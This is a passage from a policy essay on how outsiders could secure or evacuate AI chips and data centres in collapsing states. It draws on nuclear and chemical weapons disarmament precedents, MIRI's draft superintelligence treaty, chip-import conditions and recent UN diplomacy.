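| Usual holder | Governments and licensed operators | Armed forces | Mostly private companies |
| International inspectors | IAEA | OPCW | None |
| Money for emergencies | National programmes such as Nunn-Lugar | OPCW funds and foreign donors | No dedicated fund |

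The OPCW could point to a ban on chemical weapons that Syria had accepted. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud is breaking no law, so outsiders who wanted to remove its chips would have to rely on a contract, an export rule or persuasion.

The system for controlling nuclear weapons is itself in trouble. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The NPT's review conference also ended without an agreed outcome this year. A new AI agency modelled on the nuclear one would need many of the same governments to cooperate.

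### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft contains the most detailed terms. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and fund the regular budget. A technical body would coordinate the inspections.

Each member country would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared sites. It would then update its list of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any, except in an emergency. Inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing, and might need to be able to get from an international airport to each site within 12 hours. If they suspected a hidden site, the council could demand access within 24 hours.

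The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because under the timetable in the draft's appendix, authorities would register clusters of about 100 chips by day 100 but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

Some of these terms would be very useful in a collapse, because outsiders would start with a recent list of the large clusters, and the draft also allows for equipment that lets the council disable chips remotely. But the size limit would leave out some of the systems that matter most to a failing army. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips counts as eight H100s, and its 1.1 terabytes of memory is under the draft's separate limit of 1.28 terabytes, so it could run a trillion-weight model without monitoring. MIRI set the limit mainly to prevent large-scale training, and it accepts that governments can't stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

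A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable all its large clusters. The draft has no equivalent procedure for a country whose government falls, which can happen within days.

Members could also take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware, against a country or group trying to build superintelligence. The attacker would have to announce the conditions for ending the operation, and could not use it to annex territory or change the regime. This power would not cover a government that used an old model to choose targets for its drones, because that government would not be trying to build superintelligence.

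MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

### An agency, and conditions on chip imports

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more gradual route, in which an International AI Agency would grow out of the national institutes that already test advanced models. Like the IAEA, it would have two jobs: helping countries get access to AI and share its benefits, and setting safeguards and checking that countries follow them. It would only later try out audits and inspections of data centres.

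A second agreement would give the agency some power. Only countries with AI rules that the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make them. Many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

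The import rule would give a stable government a good reason to accept inspections, since it would want to buy the next generation of chips. A government that expected to fall within a month would care much less about future imports, and would already have the chips it had bought. Belfield also expects these institutions to take years or decades to build. Outsiders would therefore have to use the import rule well before a crisis to obtain a register of chips and a right of access.

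*Superintelligence Strategy* comes closer to addressing the problem of a desperate ruler. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that threats may restrain major powers, but that "rogue actors" are less predictable, so states also need to limit what they can do. They propose to keep chips with legitimate users, protect model weights and research from theft, and build safeguards into AI systems. Their plan works best if officials can tell who is legitimate at the time of sale, but a government might buy chips legitimately and lose control of them five years later.

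Searches of the web, research papers and news reports up to early December 2026 turned up no proposal to apply cooperative threat reduction to AI in unstable states. Someone may still have written one, and governments may have private plans.

The nearest current work may be a project on American AI data centres abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), published in August, warns that a host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. It also warns that the host could use the data centre as leverage in a dispute. Over nine months the project will examine which of these dangers technical, contractual or diplomatic measures could reduce. The first paper does not discuss what happens when two governments claim the same data centre. (Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supports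 the project, and Google owns data centres abroad.)

### Diplomacy in November 2026

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Governments could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

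The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI's military capabilities were within reach of non-state armed groups as well as states. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him calling for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He wants governments to use two existing UN bodies, but neither has a team that could take custody of a data centre. One is a scientific panel that gives all countries the same evidence, and the other is a Global Dialogue in which every country has a voice.

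The Barbados summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua reports that it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in developing countries. Participants called for stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, particularly in those countries. Such an institution could include an emergency team for data centres, but Xinhua mentions no plan for one.

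The United States and China have reasons of their own to cooperate. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes the danger that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to react. Safeguards against that would probably involve communication between two working governments, but they might also give officials some practice for dealing with each other in a crisis caused by a third country's AI.

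### What a prepared programme would contain

A programme for failing states could use parts of all this. In the table, "existing" means the tool or a close equivalent is in use somewhere, and "proposed" means a published work recommends it or something similar. The last column is inferred from the weapons cases.

| Part | Existing | Proposed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence terms | American security and reporting conditions | Belfield's certified AI rules | An evacuation plan and a right to inspect after a change of government |
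| Hosting contracts | Commercial contracts | Brookings will study safeguards | A list of who may order a shutdown and which services must continue |
| Keys held abroad | Confidential computing on some chips | Hardware licences, including MIRI's suggestion of approval by several countries | A share of the key for the host country |
| Triggering authority | UN Security Council, for threats to peace | MIRI's US–China council | A panel named in the contract |
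| Trained teams | Weapons inspectors and data centre technicians | Data centre inspectors | Joint teams that rehearse an evacuation |
| Compensation | Payments for weapons material | MIRI's payments to chip owners | Payment for lost use and replacement services |
| Work for specialists | Precedent of the Moscow science centre | MIRI cites it as a model for AI researchers | Jobs for the engineers who ran the system |

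The United States has already tried to attach conditions to chip sales on a global scale. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an offer to let governments double their chip allowance, to as many as 100,000 chips, if they aligned their technology security with America's. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, so nobody learned how many governments would have accepted. An offer of more chips in return for an emergency plan would follow the same principle.

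Staff would probably be easier to find than authority or money. Technicians routinely install and remove server racks, and weapons inspectors know how to seal containers and track them from one owner to the next. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends a role in AI talks for Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, which could perhaps also help train a joint team. The team would need to practise at working data centres to find problems, such as crates that don't fit the aircraft, before a wartime evacuation.

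A permanent team of sixty people at $250,000 a year each, including training and travel, would cost $15 million a year. A levy of 0.1 percent on exported AI chips would raise $35 million a year if exporters sold a million chips at $35,000 each. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the team would be cheap compared with the hardware. With a levy, the team also wouldn't have to ask for donations in the middle of an emergency.

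Compensation would cost more. Suppose a company evacuates 10,000 chips and takes two months to get them running again in another country. If it could otherwise have rented out each chip for $3 an hour, it would lose about $43 million. Buying the chips outright would cost $300 million to $400 million at 2024 prices, close to the first Nunn-Lugar budget. The host government would want compensation too. Cash might help pay for its war, so outsiders could offer hospital equipment or access to computing abroad instead, though this might still free up some of the government's own money for the war.

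Engineers would need a separate offer. In 1992 the United States made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology, according to MIRI's draft. A similar scheme might help a few hundred engineers leave a failing state or find civilian work there. It would be most useful for people who had adapted a military system that others did not understand. But if every engineer left, nobody could maintain the hospitals' systems.

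### Who decides that a government is failing?

No international body certifies that a state is failing, and an official declaration that one is could make a crisis worse. Investors might flee, officers might change sides, and the government might seize the data centre before anyone could shut it down. Foreign governments could also call a state "failing" because they disliked its policies.

A contract could list specific local events that would allow a shutdown, so that no one has to judge whether the state as a whole has collapsed. For example, it could name three: the operator's staff cannot enter the site for 48 hours, the government loses control of the road to the airport, or an armed group outside government command comes within 20 kilometres of the site. If two of these happened, a panel could order a shutdown by majority vote. The panel would have one member each from the host country,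 the exporting country and a regional organisation.

Such rules leave less room for political judgement, but people could still manipulate them. Rebels might trigger a shutdown with a single raid on the airport road, and a government might lie about who controlled the road. The panel could start with easily reversed steps, such as withholding new chips or shortening the licences on existing ones. Evacuation would come later, but if the panel waited too long, the road might already be closed.

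A shutdown could also affect the war. If only the government uses the data centre, turning it off helps the rebels, even if the panel intends to be neutral. Agreeing to the rules in peacetime is fairer, because nobody knows yet which side they will favour. But a shutdown could still help one side, and a losing ruler will probably argue that the earlier agreement no longer applies.

### When two governments claim power

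Suppose the elected president has fled to a port city while generals hold the capital and the data centre. Most foreign governments still recognise the president, who asks the panel to shut the site down, but the generals order the staff to keep it running.

The president's request would give outsiders a reasonable legal basis for withholding the keys, but it would not get a truck past the generals' checkpoints. The programme should therefore treat permission and safe passage as separate problems. Libya's chemicals were removed in 2016 at the request of the recognised authorities, but local forces had to guard the operation. An evacuation might similarly require both the president's signature and a practical arrangement with the generals, who could present that arrangement as a form of recognition.

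This gets harder if foreign governments disagree about who the president is. The contract could name the host's panel member in advance and keep that person in place until both sides agree on a successor. But the person might flee, die or join one of the factions, so the contract would also need a rule for an empty seat.

A treaty would have an advantage over a contract because a new government would inherit its predecessor's obligations on AI, just as Syria's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention survived Assad's fall. But a militia that had captured a server room would not feel bound by either a treaty or a contract.

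### Hospitals, banks and data laws

The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres quickly disrupted payments. An orderly shutdown could do the same if nobody had moved the civilian work elsewhere first. Under MIRI's draft, those carrying out Protective Actions should limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which would give little assurance to a hospital that depended on the data centre.

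A better plan would be to keep tested copies of essential services in another country and switch to them before the shutdown. But a provider that moves sensitive data abroad to save it from seizure or destruction may violate rules that require the data to stay in the country, according to an article on CircleID, a site about internet policy. The host's parliament could pass an emergency exception in advance, limited to named services and a few months.

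Some services would fail if the country lost its internet connection, so hospitals might need a small local system. An army could seize that system, and a server that plans deliveries could also help assign targets. A programme that protects civilians properly will probably have to leave some usable computing behind.

### Would the great powers run it?

MIRI's draft would give the United States and China a veto over the council's decisions, including challenge inspections. Either country could use it to protect an allied government that was failing. The UN Security Council has a similar problem, since each of its five permanent members has a veto. But excluding the great powers would not work well either, because they control most of the chips, aircraft and intelligence. The removal of Syria's chemicals went ahead because the United States and Russia agreed on it, even though Russia was Assad's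 ally.

China also proposed its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. An article from NIPP, an American security research institute, criticises it as a rival to the British and American institutes that test AI models. If two systems develop, a country could choose its chip supplier partly based on which great power seemed less likely to turn the chips off. The United States and China might still agree on a narrow rule for chips captured by armed groups, since those groups could capture either country's exports.

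Giving the host and a neutral country a say would make the system more legitimate, but slower. If three countries each hold a necessary part of a key, any one of them can prevent the chips' licences from being renewed, deliberately or by failing to answer. If two parts are enough, the exporting country and one ally could renew the licences over the host's objections, or withhold their parts and let the licences expire. The parties would have to decide whether they worried more about one country blocking renewal or two countries overruling the third.

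### The push towards home-grown systems

Countries that fear a foreign shut-off have a reason to build their own data centres, train their own models and buy chips from several suppliers. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. Her demand is reasonable for a small country with little influence over American export rules, but it conflicts with foreign control of the keys.

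A government might accept foreign-held keys in exchange for cheaper chips, protection against a shut-off during an ordinary trade dispute, and a seat on the panel. The outsiders holding the keys could also publish each decision and pay a penalty if an arbitrator found that they had misused their power. These promises would appeal most to governments that already trusted the supplier, and least to rulers planning to use AI against their own people.

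Participants at the summit also suggested regional pools of AI chips that would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. A pool in a stable neighbouring country could also serve as a security measure, though the participants did not propose it as one. If a government in the region collapsed, the chips would already be abroad, and the operator could close the army's account while keeping the hospitals' accounts open. Member countries would have to trust the neighbour that hosted the pool, and an army could still avoid this control by keeping a few servers at home.
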